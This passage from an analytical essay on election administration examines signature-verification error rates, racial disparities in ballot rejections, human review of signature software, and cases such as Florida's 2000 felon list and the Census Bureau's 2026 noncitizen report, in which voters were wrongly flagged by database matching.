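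Voters' own responses provide better evidence, because when a voter cures a rejected signature, the rejection was almost certainly a false positive. In Clark County, Nevada, in November 2020, officials initially rejected 6,864 ballots for signature mismatch, and 5,506 of the voters cured them. At least 80 percent of the initial rejections were therefore wrong. The other 1,358 ballots did not count. They could have been forgeries, or genuine ballots from voters who didn't cure their signatures for some other reason, such as being on holiday.

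Washington's cure data cover more elections but combine missing signatures with apparent mismatches. Allard, Grumbach and colleagues (2026), in *Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State*, examined nearly 24 million ballots from the primaries and general elections of 2020 to 2024. Officials challenged 373,868 of them, or 1.6 percent, because the signature was missing or didn't seem to match. Mismatches accounted for 68 percent of the challenges in primaries and 79 percent in general elections. Voters cured roughly 60 percent of all challenged ballots. This is not an error rate, because it includes missing signatures, which are not reviewers' mistakes, but it seems unlikely that most of the mismatch challenges were correct.

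Washington's cure procedure also has a weakness, because a voter whose hand shakes has to pass a second handwriting comparison to overturn the result of the first. The voter returns a form with another signature, and staff may accept the ballot if the new signature matches the one on the envelope. Colorado's procedure avoids this problem by using a copy of an identification document.

### What Washington's auditors found

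The Washington State Auditor's *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022) is among the most thorough official reviews of signature decisions. The state legislature ordered this audit of rejected ballots in 2020, partly to find out whether counties had rejected the right ones.

The auditors drew a random sample of 7,257 signature comparisons from the 2020 general election in 16 counties that had handled about 87 percent of the state's ballots. They first ran the signatures through Parascript's signature software. If the software classified a signature as genuine and the county had accepted it, the auditors treated the decision as appropriate without looking at it themselves. They examined every case in which the software's result differed from the county's decision or the software flagged a possible forgery, using the same State Patrol training that county workers receive. When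 two auditors disagreed with a county, two experienced employees of the Secretary of State's office reviewed the signatures.

The auditors disagreed with the counties about 201 ballots, and the state employees upheld the disagreement on 158 of them. After weighting the sample to represent all the ballots, the auditors estimated that 98.7 percent of county decisions were appropriate.

Counties rejected only 0.72 percent of ballots for reasons other than lateness, so a clerk who accepted every envelope without looking would have matched their decisions more than 99 percent of the time. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the overall agreement rate about the small number of ballots that counties rejected, which are the ones that matter to a voter. The remaining 1.3 percent would come to about 47,000 decisions, but the whole state rejected fewer than 30,000 ballots. Many of the disputed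 decisions must therefore have been signatures that a county accepted and the reviewers doubted.

The audit also measured whether trained reviewers agreed with each other rather than whether they were right. State employees looked at the same images as the counties, and nobody asked the voters whether they had signed. As with the license file in the earlier example, the second review couldn't correct a mistake that both reviewers made.

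At least one auditor disagreed with the county on 542 of the sampled signature comparisons, or about 7 percent. Some county reviewers said they looked for at least three similarities between signatures, while others could not say how many they looked for.

The differences between counties are the audit's strongest evidence that reviewers add errors of their own. After accounting for voters' age, race, voting history and other characteristics, the auditors estimated that ballots in two counties were 18 times as likely to be rejected for a mismatch as ballots in Yakima County. Handwriting is unlikely to differ that much between counties. Counties with low rejection rates tended to accept less conclusive signatures, so probably some counties were too strict, or others were too lenient, or both. Counties with low rejection rates also had higher cure rates, 65 percent compared with 50, so some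 of the gap arose after the signature review.

### Racial disparities and the dispute over bias

Washington doesn't record voters' race, so the auditors estimated it from names and neighborhoods. The table below shows how often counties rejected ballots in 2020 for any reason except lateness. The last column accounts for county, age, voting history and the other characteristics in the auditors' model. (It gives odds ratios, which for an event this rare are close to ratios of probabilities.)

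| Group | Rejection rate | Compared with white voters | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.63% | 1 | 1 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.24% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Hispanic | 1.57% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Black | 2.49% | 4.0 | 1.9 |

Much of the raw gap therefore reflects other differences between the groups, particularly age and experience. Counties rejected 2.68 percent of ballots from voters aged 18 to 21 and 0.17 percent from those over 64, and they rejected first-time voters' ballots more than five times as often as other voters'. Young people have had less practice signing their names, and the election office may have only one earlier signature for comparison. But adjusting for these differences doesn't remove the gap, which remains large for Black voters. The disparities persisted in general elections from 2020 to 2024, when counties rejected 0.9 percent of white voters' ballots, 1.3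 percent of Black voters' and 1.5 percent of Hispanic and Asian voters', according to the UW Elections Database (2025) at the University of Washington.

The auditors looked for bias in the 542 inconclusive comparisons, where they thought a reviewer's unconscious assumptions were most likely to affect the outcome. They found no racial pattern and suggested that language or cultural barriers might be responsible. This is weak evidence either way, because the groups were small once the cases were divided by ethnicity and decision, and because the auditors could read many of the names in the signatures and so might have shared any bias the counties had.

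Herndon and colleagues reject the auditors' explanation. They found that in six general elections from 2019 to 2024, Washington counties rejected 1.03 percent of ballots from voters with Hispanic surnames for signature mismatch, compared with 0.46 percent for voters with white surnames. Rejection rates for lateness, where reviewers have no discretion, were much closer, at 0.37 and 0.30 percent. If unfamiliarity with voting by mail were the cause, they argue, late ballots would show a similar disparity.

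But a group might have more signature mismatches for innocent reasons without also having more late ballots. A 19-year-old's signature may be unstable even if the ballot arrives a week early. Their comparison doesn't account for age or voting experience, and the audit suggests that adjusting for them would shrink the gap considerably. The audit's model adjusts for too much, because it treats an earlier rejection as a characteristic of the voter. If biased reviewers had rejected someone's primary ballot, the model could attribute part of that voter's next rejection to the voter's record instead of to the reviewers.

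The signature experiment was designed to avoid these difficulties. The researchers randomly assigned nine Hispanic names and fifteen white names to volunteers of various backgrounds. Participants accepted 55 percent of the signatures with Hispanic names and 60.5 percent of those with white names, a gap of 5.5 percentage points, or 4.1 after weighting to match Washington's population.

Herndon and colleagues attribute the gap to the names, since these were the only systematic difference between the two sets. But only nine people signed the Hispanic names, and random assignment may not balance groups that small. If acceptance rates for individual signatures typically varied by 15 percentage points around the average, chance alone would commonly produce a gap of about 6 points between a set of nine and a set of fifteen, because some volunteers sign more consistently than others. The study's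 confidence interval is narrow because it had 1,797 participants, and it does not account for the uncertainty from having only 24 signers.

Another result is harder to explain by chance. Participants who reported warmer feelings toward white people than toward immigrants accepted fewer of the Hispanic-named signatures, but not fewer of the white-named ones. Sloppy signatures wouldn't explain this pattern. Names probably influence some reviewers, though nobody has measured the size of the effect well, and age, experience and county practice probably account for much of the remaining difference. A better test would have the same reviewers judge many more signatures, or hide the printed names from half of a county's staff and compare rejection rates.

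### Clark County's signature machine

Software may not avoid these problems. The best-documented case is its use in Clark County, Nevada, in 2020. The county bought an Agilis ballot-sorting machine with Parascript's signature software to cope with pandemic mail voting. The trial court's findings in *Law v. Whitmer* (2020), a challenge to the state's presidential result, describe how the county used it.

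The county set the software's passing score at 40 on a scale of 1 to 100. The score is not the percent chance that a signature is genuine. When a worker was unsure about a signature that scored below 40, colleagues compared it with the voter's whole signature history. If it remained doubtful, it went to the registrar.

The software accepted only about 30 percent of signatures, mainly because many of the reference images from the Department of Motor Vehicles were too blurred for it to recognize as signatures. Human reviewers checked the remaining 318,000 or so envelopes and cleared about 98 percent of them. Four in five of the signatures they rejected turned out to be genuine when the voters responded. In the end, about one in 230 of the signatures that the software had not accepted led to an uncounted ballot.

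| Stage in Clark County, November 2020 | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Mail ballots received | about 455,000 |
| Not accepted by the software | about 318,000 |
| Initially rejected by reviewers | 6,864 |
| Not cured by the voter | 1,358 |

Human review clearly corrected errors here, since it would have been absurd to reject everything the software couldn't match. But the reviewers also made several thousand errors of their own, most of which voters later corrected.

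The lawsuits mostly raised the opposite worry, that the machine accepted signatures it should not have. In *Kraus v. Cegavske*, decided days before the election, a state judge held that Nevada law allowed officials to check signatures electronically, and found no evidence that the county's setting had led it to accept a fraudulent ballot or reject a valid one. Three days after the election, a federal judge refused to stop the county from using the machine. In *Law v. Whitmer*, Republican elector candidates argued that the setting was impermissibly low and the reference images too poor. The court found that the record did not support their argument. Poor images caused the software to refer signatures to people rather than accept them, and the machine's seller testified that any setting between 15 and 85 would have given similar results. Nevada's Supreme Court affirmed the decision.

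The court also relied on the political scientist Michael Herron, who had analyzed North Carolina's 9th district. Herron compared the initial mismatch rate in Clark County, 1.51 percent, with the rate in Washoe County, which didn't use an Agilis machine, 1.53 percent. If Clark's software had been passing large numbers of signatures that a person would reject, Clark's rate should have been noticeably lower. But the comparison covers only two counties, which could have reached similar rates for different reasons.

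These rulings show that the challengers had little evidence. The candidates' witnesses described individual signatures that looked odd to them, and some had never seen the voter's reference signature. But none of the courts measured how often the software wrongly accepted a signature, because nobody had produced the data. Similarly, a court can find that a county followed the law in rejecting signatures even if the county was wrong about them. In a close 2024 council race in Maui County, Hawaii, six voters declared that nothing was wrong with the signatures the county had found deficient, Fortune (2024) reports. The state Supreme Court unanimously upheld the result, saying that the clerk had given voters reasonable notice.

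### Testing the software

There is little public evidence on the software's accuracy. Herndon and colleagues suggest that counties consider automatic verification to reduce human subjectivity, but say little is known about how vendors train these proprietary tools or how accurate they are. Recommendations on the California Senate's website call for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that tests face recognition software, to test signature products for accuracy and bias.

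North Carolina's 2024 pilot was one of the few public trials. Carolina Public Press reports that it cost more than $450,000, mostly for equipment, and took 80 staff hours in Durham County alone. But the state would have had to add forgeries to find out whether the software catches them, since the real ballots may have included none.

Washoe County now audits its software during each election. A bipartisan team examines at least 1 percent of the signatures the software has accepted, and if the team rejects one, the county must stop using the equipment and notify the state. This test for false acceptances is strict and may be too strict. If the team wrongly rejected one genuine signature in a thousand, software that accepted only genuine signatures would still have a 63 percent chance of failing an audit of 1,000 signatures. In practice, the county can pass only if the reviewers are very lenient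 or the software accepts only obvious matches, and the software's passing score of 72 suggests the latter. The audit doesn't cover genuine signatures that the software failed to match.

In Arizona, lawyers used signature software in 2024 to challenge candidates' petitions, but the software proved faulty and courts dismissed the lawsuits, according to the Arizona Capitol Times' *Automated petition review* (2026). Lawyers there still insist on human review. Colorado lawmakers considered requiring more human review of ballot signatures. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1080* (2026), as introduced in February, would replace the single election judge who first checks a signature with a bipartisan team.

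### Officials who receive a machine's advice

In Clark County, reviewers overruled the machine about 98 percent of the time, so they showed little automation bias. Such bias is more likely when a flag looks like a finding, such as a database result that reads "noncitizen". The most relevant experiments come from outside elections, and their results are mixed.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction, attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in the first experiment (605 people), the second (904) or the third (1,345 civil servants).

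The experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in an expert, so they tested only one version of automation bias, although the result is often summarized as a lack of it. A clerk who accepts all advice from either source would show no difference between the two and would still be a poor reviewer of flags.

Participants in the second experiment also showed *selective adherence*, which means they followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype about the person concerned. Again, it made no difference whether the advice came from an algorithm. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. That's plausible, though the effect may also be less robust than the second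 experiment implied. In elections, a reviewer might accept a noncitizen flag more readily when the voter has a foreign-sounding name, but none of these experiments tested that.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines real decisions by call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers saw a risk score for each report of possible abuse or neglect and decided whether to investigate. Because of a technical fault, some of the scores shown were wrong. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

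This is good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in ordinary work. But the workers had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so the result supports giving reviewers a second source of information more than it supports human review in general.

A larger experiment from 2025 is less encouraging. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. A single biased recommendation looks much like a fair one, so professionals who see one case at a time can't easily notice a pattern that an office could find by counting across hundreds of cases.

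One experiment on public attitudes, *Signed, Sealed, Counted*, does concern elections. Survey respondents trusted automated and non-automated signature checks about equally, but had no clear idea what score should lead officials to reject a ballot. When something went wrong, they blamed election officials more than algorithms, though this varied with the kind of error and the respondent's party. Officials therefore take most of the blame for a threshold that voters don't understand and that the officials may not have chosen.

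### Whether oversight rules make things worse

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Research suggests that people often cannot tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, and that explanations of its output don't reliably help. Green also argued that the policies give agencies a reason to adopt tools they could not otherwise defend. An agency can justify using an algorithm that makes too many mistakes to decide cases alone by pointing to the human reviewer, and if the reviewer approves a mistake, the agency and vendor can blame the reviewer.

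Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the decision.

Green's objection is strongest where the machine's output counts against the voter and the reviewer has no independent evidence, as when a registrar reviews a citizenship flag by looking at the same record again. It applies less well to signature software that can only accept ballots. Removing the reviewers in that case would mean either rejecting hundreds of thousands of genuine signatures or abandoning the check, and removing the software would just give the reviewers more to do.

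A common reply is that bad results come from badly designed review, and that better design can help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, such as showing it only after they had made their own decision. These reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. The task was choosing healthier meals, which is very different from reviewing suspected fraud in a county election office. Still, an office could easily hide the machine's score until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

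This reply doesn't really contradict Green, who objects to assuming, without testing, that review works. Testing signature review would be cheap. An office could mix a few hundred signature pairs known to be genuine, and some known to be forged, into reviewers' normal work and count how many of each they reject. Most election offices already have suitable genuine pairs from voters who cured their ballots by showing identification.

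## Cases in which flagged voters were wrongly accused

Most wrong flags never become known outside the election office. In the cases below, officials or activists acted on flags before anyone checked them properly, and citizens then had to show that they were not felons, foreigners or criminals. Nearly all the software did plain database matching. Courts and official inquiries later examined most of these episodes, so there are fairly detailed accounts of how they went wrong. The cases can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen, because a list that officials quietly check and correct rarely leads to a lawsuit.

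### Florida's felon list, 2000

Miami's 1997 mayoral election included ballots cast in the names of dead people and by felons who had lost the right to vote. Florida's legislature responded by requiring the state to hire a private company to search the voter rolls. The state paid DBT Online, a data company, about $3.2 million for the work. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Voting Irregularities in Florida During the 2000 Presidential Election*, DBT compared the statewide voter file with death records, Florida's criminal records and, at the state's request, felony convictions from ten other states.

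The matching rules were deliberately loose. Last names needed to agree only 90 percent, and first and middle names could come in either order, so Deborah Ann could match Ann Deborah. George Bruder, a DBT vice president, testified that the company had warned the state to expect many false positives and had recommended narrower rules. Emmett Mitchell, a lawyer for the state's elections division, wrote in explanation that "we want to capture more names that possibly aren't matches". The county election supervisors would make the final decision.

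Like a strict signature threshold, this is defensible, but it puts all the weight on the reviewers, and Florida gave them little help.

The list DBT delivered in April 2000 named 65,776 possible felons. In May the company discovered that about 8,000 of them should not have been listed, because they had only committed misdemeanors in Texas. Some counties had already written to these voters. The head of the elections division believed that nobody lost a registration because of this mistake. Elected African American officials said that the correction came too late and that some voters found out on Election Day. The corrected list still named 57,746 people as possible felons.

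DBT had tested its work in 1999 by checking 6,760 records by hand, and found five errors, or 0.07 percent. But the test seems to have measured only whether the program followed the state's instructions, which counted a voter with a name similar to a felon's as a correct match. Bruder denied that false positives made the list inaccurate, since they reflected the search the state had ordered.

The Florida Department of Law Enforcement answered about 5,000 voters who contacted it after learning by mail that they were on the list. About half of them, roughly 2,500 people, had no felony conviction in Florida. That share can't be applied to the whole list, because people who know they have no conviction are more likely to appeal, and some of those cleared in Florida may have had convictions elsewhere.

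On the state's instructions, DBT also listed people whose convictions came from states that automatically restore felons' voting rights, and Florida expected them to apply for clemency again. Two Florida appeals courts had already ruled that people who arrive in the state with their civil rights do not need to. The state's clemency office confirmed this in a letter to election officials only after the election, a week after the commission held a hearing on the subject. Exact name matching would not have prevented these contextual errors, because the convictions were real and belonged to the people listed.

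State law required the 67 county supervisors to verify the names but did not specify a method. Miami-Dade County told voters that they had a felony conviction and would lose their registration in 30 days unless they showed otherwise. Leon County wrote, "We do not know if this list is accurate", and offered to help clear up any mistake, though it too removed people who did not reply within 30 days. Okaloosa County enclosed a prepaid envelope and promised an apology to anyone with no conviction. Only some supervisors tried again when a letter went unanswered. In Madison County, supervisor Linda Howell checked names with the county clerk. She also received a letter from the state that wrongly identified her as a felon.

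In August 1998 Ethel Baxter, an earlier head of the elections division, sent the counties several memos urging them to confirm the information before removing anyone and to let people whose eligibility was in doubt vote after signing an affidavit. The commission found no similar warnings from state officials before November 2000.

George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Nobody can say whether the felon list affected that result, because supervisors did not have to tell the state whom they had removed, and the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights concluded that it was impossible to count the voters wrongly turned away. Two commissioners, Thernstrom and Redenbaugh (2001), dissented in *The Florida Election Report*, arguing that the whole inquiry had little basis in fact and relied on deeply flawed statistics. Their dissent is a reason to be careful with the commission's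 conclusions about race, but it matters less for the findings on the matching rules and the appeals, where the evidence came mostly from witnesses and documents supplied by the state and DBT.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in January 2001, and the defendants settled one by one. People For the American Way, which supported the plaintiffs, reported that the state agreed to restore voters it had wrongly removed and to match records more accurately. But Voice Media Group's *Felon Follies* reported that these voters would not be back on the rolls in time to vote in 2002, more than two years after some were removed in the summer of 2000, although they could still cast provisional ballots.

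Florida then tightened its matching by requiring a person's race to match in both the criminal records and the voter roll. But the two sources classified Hispanic people differently, so the new list missed most felons who described themselves as Hispanic. It also included people whose voting rights the state had restored, many of them Black Democrats. The state scrapped the list in July 2004 after reporters found both problems (Sun Journal, 2004).

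### Florida's noncitizen list, 2012

In 2012 Florida looked for noncitizens by comparing the voter roll with driver's license data. The Miami Herald reported on May 10 that the state had found nearly 2,700 of them. Some license records predated the holder's naturalization, and citizens began receiving letters telling them to prove their citizenship or lose their registration.

According to the Federal Judicial Center's history of the lawsuits that followed, *Purging Noncitizen Voter Registrations* (2023), Florida sued the Department of Homeland Security for access to federal citizenship records only on June 11, a month after the figure of 2,700 had appeared in the press. The Justice Department sued Florida the next day to stop the removals. Federal officials eventually agreed to share the data, and in late September the state announced a new list of 198 potentially ineligible voters, 36 of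 whom might have voted illegally. If all 198 had been on the first list, about 7 percent of the voters originally flagged were still under suspicion after a check against a second source.

In June a federal judge declined to issue an emergency order because he found that Florida had abandoned the program. The appeals court later noted that removals had continued in May and June. In 2014, 17 months after the 2012 election, it held that the program had broken the 90-day rule. Judge William Zloch, who had to carry out that ruling, complained that noncitizens would stay on the rolls for the last 90 days before an election and that Florida could do nothing practical about it. His complaint seems too strong, because the appeals court had expressly left the state free to investigate and remove individuals.

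In September 2012, Florida reached a settlement with 1199SEIU, a health care workers' union that had sued the state. The union reported that the state would tell counties to reinstate people they had improperly removed and would write to thousands of citizens to confirm that they could vote in November. Poll workers could not refuse people a regular ballot because they had been on the list. The state said it had planned to do all this anyway, which the union denied.

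### Texas in 2019 and Alabama in 2024

Texas repeated Florida's mistake on a much larger scale. In January 2019, Secretary of State David Whitley announced that about 95,000 registered voters had at some point shown the driver's license agency documents indicating that they weren't citizens, and that about 58,000 of them had voted in at least one election since 1996. The state attorney general promoted the announcement on social media as a voter fraud alert, and President Trump repeated the 58,000 figure as a count of noncitizens who had voted.

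Tens of thousands of people become citizens in Texas every year, so a long list based on old license records was bound to include many of them. The state also failed to remove about 25,000 voters who had already given the license agency proof of citizenship, although this information was in its own files when it announced the list. Within days, it told counties to disregard those names.

Some counties had already mailed letters demanding proof of citizenship within 30 days. In February, federal judge Fred Biery barred counties from removing anyone on the list without the court's approval. He found no evidence of widespread fraud and described the letters as threatening to legal voters. In April, Texas agreed to drop the program and pay $450,000 in legal costs. Whitley left office a month later, after the state senate declined to confirm him. The settlement ended the search before anyone had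 established how many of the other 70,000 were noncitizens. It also led Texas to adopt the date filter.

In August 2024 Alabama's Secretary of State, Wes Allen, announced that 3,251 registered voters had once received a noncitizen identification number from the Department of Homeland Security. He told counties to make their registrations inactive and referred all of them to the attorney general for possible prosecution. Allen's list had the same weakness as the Texas one, because an old immigration number stays on file after a person naturalizes. It also included at least one person who had been a citizen from birth, because of an error in a state employment record.

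At a court hearing that October, Allen's chief of staff acknowledged that more than 2,000 of the 3,251, over 60 percent, were eligible to vote. Judge Anna Manasco ordered the state to restore the registrations because Allen had started the program 84 days before the election, inside the 90-day window. She also ordered him to tell the attorney general that the list he had sent was inaccurate. Without that correction, a voter back on the roll could still be a suspect in a criminal file and might have no way of knowing it.

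### Virginia citizens in the "Alien Invasion" reports

When a private group makes the accusation, the voter may get no notice or hearing. The Public Interest Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, published two reports titled "Alien Invasion" in 2016 and 2017, which claimed that thousands of noncitizens had registered to vote in Virginia. The second put the number at more than 5,500. Appendices listed people by name, in some cases with home addresses and telephone numbers.

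The foundation had obtained lists of registrations that Virginia officials had canceled because of doubts about citizenship. Usually the voter had answered a citizenship question on a form wrongly or not at all, and had then failed to reply to a letter. Officials had canceled the registrations by default, but the foundation published the cancellations as findings about the voters' citizenship. The lists included Eliud Bonilla, an American of Puerto Rican descent, and others who, like him, had been citizens from birth.

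Bonilla and other voters sued for defamation and intimidation. Under a 2019 settlement, the foundation removed the personal information from its website, and its president, J. Christian Adams, apologized to the plaintiffs. Nobody checked the whole list, so the number of citizens on it is unknown. The foundation could have identified some of the citizens by calling the phone numbers it had published.

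### Mark Andrews and *2000 Mules*

The 2022 film *2000 Mules*, by the commentator Dinesh D'Souza, claimed that paid "mules" had stuffed ballot drop boxes in the 2020 election. The activist group True the Vote supplied the research. It had bought mobile phone location data and flagged phones that went near several drop boxes and several nonprofit offices.

Phone location data can place a person near a drop box, but it can't show that the person put anything in. Drop boxes stand outside libraries and government buildings, and plenty of delivery drivers pass several in a day. In 2021 the group True the Vote gave Georgia's state investigators a list of 279 phones that had repeatedly come within 100 feet of a drop box. The investigators replied that the list did not amount to probable cause to investigate anyone.

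The film also used surveillance video, including a clip of Mark Andrews, a voter in Gwinnett County, Georgia, putting five ballots into a drop box. His face was blurred, and D'Souza told viewers that they were watching a crime. State investigators found that the ballots belonged to Andrews, his wife and their three adult children, which made the delivery legal. The state election board dismissed the complaint against him in May 2022, the month of the film's wide release. The film stayed in circulation, and a book version followed that autumn.

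Andrews sued, and in May 2024 the publisher, Salem Media Group, apologized to him and stopped distributing the film and the book. D'Souza apologized later that year and acknowledged that the people in the videos had not been matched to the phone data, although viewers would naturally have assumed they had. A few minutes with the state's voter records would have shown that five people named Andrews lived at one address, but by the time investigators checked them, the accusation was already scheduled for release.

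### Mass challenges

In many states, a voter can formally challenge another voter's registration. These laws date from a time when a challenger might know that a neighbor had moved away, but software now makes mass challenges possible. In December 2020, before Georgia's two Senate runoffs, True the Vote announced challenges to more than 364,000 voters who appeared from postal records to have moved. Most counties rejected them. Fair Fight, a voting rights group, sued, and after a trial Judge Steve Jones ruled in January 2024 that the challenges did not amount to illegal intimidation. He also found that the list utterly lacked reliability and came close to recklessness. The two findings are compatible because the legal test for intimidation does not depend on the accuracy of a challenger's data.

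EagleAI, a program that activists began promoting in 2023, makes this kind of challenge easier. Despite its name, it seems to be mainly a matching tool. It compares the voter roll with other records, such as changes of address, and lets volunteers review the results and prepare challenge forms. The volunteers are in principle human reviewers, but they see only what the software has gathered and have no power to look up driver's license files or Social Security numbers, so county officials still have to do the independent check. Columbia County, Georgia, agreed in late 2023 to use EagleAI for its own list maintenance.

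Voter challenges burden the county far more than the challenger, who loses nothing if they are all wrong. If a volunteer files 1,000 challenges and a clerk needs ten minutes for each, the county has to find 167 hours of staff time, often in the weeks when it is also sending out mail ballots.

In 2021, Cyber Ninjas, a firm that Republicans in the Arizona state senate had hired to review the 2020 election, questioned 34,278 voter registration records in Maricopa County after comparing the roll with commercial data. Richer (2026), who ran the county's response, writes in *The Census Bureau’s Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations* that staff checked every record and agreed with the firm about 37, or roughly one in 930. The county was judging its own records, so a skeptic might want a third party to repeat the review, but only enormous bias could make a reasonable list appear to have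 just 37 correct entries.

### The Census Bureau's 24,000

On August 18, 2026, President Trump said that noncitizens had cast more than 24,000 votes in the 2020 election and that this proved he had won it. His source was the U.S. Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* (2026), an unsigned seven-page report. It classified over 128 million voter records as belonging to citizens and over 24,000 as belonging to noncitizens, both with "high confidence". It left more than 32 million records for later.

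The report's own figures contradict the claim about the result. The bureau counted 1,100 noncitizen voters in Arizona, where Joe Biden won by 10,457 votes, 400 in Georgia, where he won by 11,779, and 500 in Wisconsin, where he won by 20,682. No one knows whom those noncitizens voted for.

It is harder to judge whether 24,000 noncitizens voted at all. The analysts used the bureau's own system to link each voter in a commercial file from Data-Clear to federal records. According to Democracy Docket's *Trump attempts to use U.S. Census Bureau to revive 2020 election lies*, they then treated anyone who appeared in a federal noncitizen record as a possible noncitizen voter, and excluded about 63,800 former green card holders after finding evidence that they had become citizens by Election Day. The site's founder is a Democratic election lawyer, but its account of these steps follows the report's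 appendix closely.

This was a real attempt to deal with the error that ruined the Florida, Texas and Alabama lists. How well it worked depends on how many naturalizations the search missed. If it missed about 27 percent of the naturalized voters among the candidates, those voters alone would account for all 24,000. The true figure may be much lower, but the report doesn't estimate it. Richer quotes a related objection from Gabriel Sterling, who helped run Georgia's investigations of noncitizen voting. Sterling objected that the report doesn't discuss people who became citizens as children through a parent, and whose citizenship may not be on record.

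The table of birthplaces might be a sign of this. It lists 700 supposed noncitizen voters from Germany and 350 from South Korea, but only 250 each from China and India, even though far more noncitizens in the United States come from those two countries. Some of the difference could come from stepchildren of American soldiers, adopted children, and long-settled German immigrants who wrongly thought they could vote.

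The analysts could also have linked a voter to somebody else's immigration record. NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026) quotes Carolyn Carlson, the president of Data-Clear, confirming that her firm's file had no Social Security numbers. Without them, the linking system has to rely on names, birth dates, sex and addresses. Carlson had supplied the file to help the bureau with the 2030 census and had not expected this use.

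The law professor Justin Levitt argued that the result could be pure error, since 24,000 is only 0.019 percent of the records and a false positive rate of that size would not be unusual (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Experts skewer new Trump administration analysis claiming noncitizens voted in 2020*). However, most wrong links would attach a voter to another citizen and do no damage, so the error rate would have to be higher than 0.019 percent to produce 24,000 false noncitizens. If 8 percent of the people whom voters could be confused with are noncitizens, it would take 300,000 wrong links, or about 0.23 percent of the records. Fewer would be enough if, as seems likely, people in immigrant communities are more often confused with one another. An error rate of 0.23 percent is still low for record linkage without a unique identifier, so Levitt's conclusion probably holds.

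State investigations give another reason for doubt.

| State | Census Bureau: noncitizens who voted in 2020 | State review |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 400 | Fewer than a dozen who had voted before the 2024 audit |
| Michigan | 600 | 15 who voted in November 2024 |
| Utah | 100 | 13 on the rolls in 2026 who had voted since 2018 |

The two columns don't measure the same thing, because people leave the rolls and Michigan's review covered a different election. Utah's total isn't settled either. O'Hara's *Dissecting the "Beginning Analysis" of Noncitizen Voting* cites one registered noncitizen and no votes. Still, ordinary turnover seems unlikely to explain gaps this large in all three states.

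O'Hara used to run the bureau's research on administrative records. She and other former staff objected that the report had no named author, no measure of uncertainty and no discussion of bias. A bureau employee told NPR anonymously that career civil servants had not done the work and that the team included people connected with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded. The American Statistical Association (2026) pointed out that the bureau's own standards require measures of uncertainty and enough documentation for others to repeat the analysis. The association asked the bureau to take the report down and renounce it. House Oversight Democrats (2026) demanded on September 4 that the bureau rescind it.

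The bureau did not answer reporters' questions. The White House sent Nissenbaum a link to a social media post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the bureau. Lutnick described the report as "just the beginning", according to Common Dreams. No revision or second installment seems to have appeared since.

The bureau published no names, so it did not expose anyone as the Virginia reports did, but nobody outside the bureau can test its claim. Georgia's Republican Secretary of State, Brad Raffensperger, wrote to the bureau's acting director to ask for identifying details of the 400 alleged noncitizens in his state so that his office could investigate. Maricopa County, by contrast, had 34,278 records to look up, so it could show that Cyber Ninjas was wrong.

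### How the failures compare

| Case | Public claim came before checking | Checked against an independent record first | Loose matching | Voters had to clear themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2000 | No | Only in some counties | Yes | Yes |
| Florida, 2012 | Yes | No | Not the main problem | Yes |
| Texas, 2019 | Yes | No | Not the main problem | Yes |
| Alabama, 2024 | Yes | No | Not the main problem | Yes |
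| "Alien Invasion" | Yes | No | Not the main problem | Yes, by suing |
| *2000 Mules* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by suing |
| Georgia challenges, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | Only where a county accepted the challenge |
| Census Bureau, 2026 | Yes | In part | Unknown | No, because there were no names |

Loose matching was absent or secondary in half of these cases, though it gets most of the attention in accounts of Florida in 2000. An office can fix it fairly easily, as long as it tests the new rules for the opposite error, which Florida failed to do in 2004. The lack of a second source did more damage. In Texas, the license agency already had the proof that cleared 25,000 people. Florida had not yet obtained the federal data that cut its noncitizen list by more than 90 percent. These governments employed reviewers, who might well have caught the errors if they had received the evidence along with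 the lists.

Corrections are less effective once a figure has been published. Texas withdrew a quarter of its names within a week, but it could not correct the figure of 58,000 illegal voters for everyone who had heard it. An official who has announced a number also has a reason to defend it, and the reviewers who work for that official know this.

Requiring flagged voters to prove their eligibility protects those who open their mail and have a document such as a passport at hand. It causes errors when officials treat a failure to reply as evidence that the flag was correct. Most of the Wisconsin voters wrongly listed as movers never answered their postcard. There is no obvious reason to expect a much higher reply rate for letters about felonies or citizenship, and a frightening letter could get fewer replies.

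Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because some flagged voters are ineligible. In Florida in 2012, waiting would have meant holding the list from May until late September. Up to 198 possibly ineligible people would have stayed on the rolls through the August primary, but most of the other 2,500 people on the list would never have received a letter.

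## Citizenship checks of American voter rolls, 2025 to 2026

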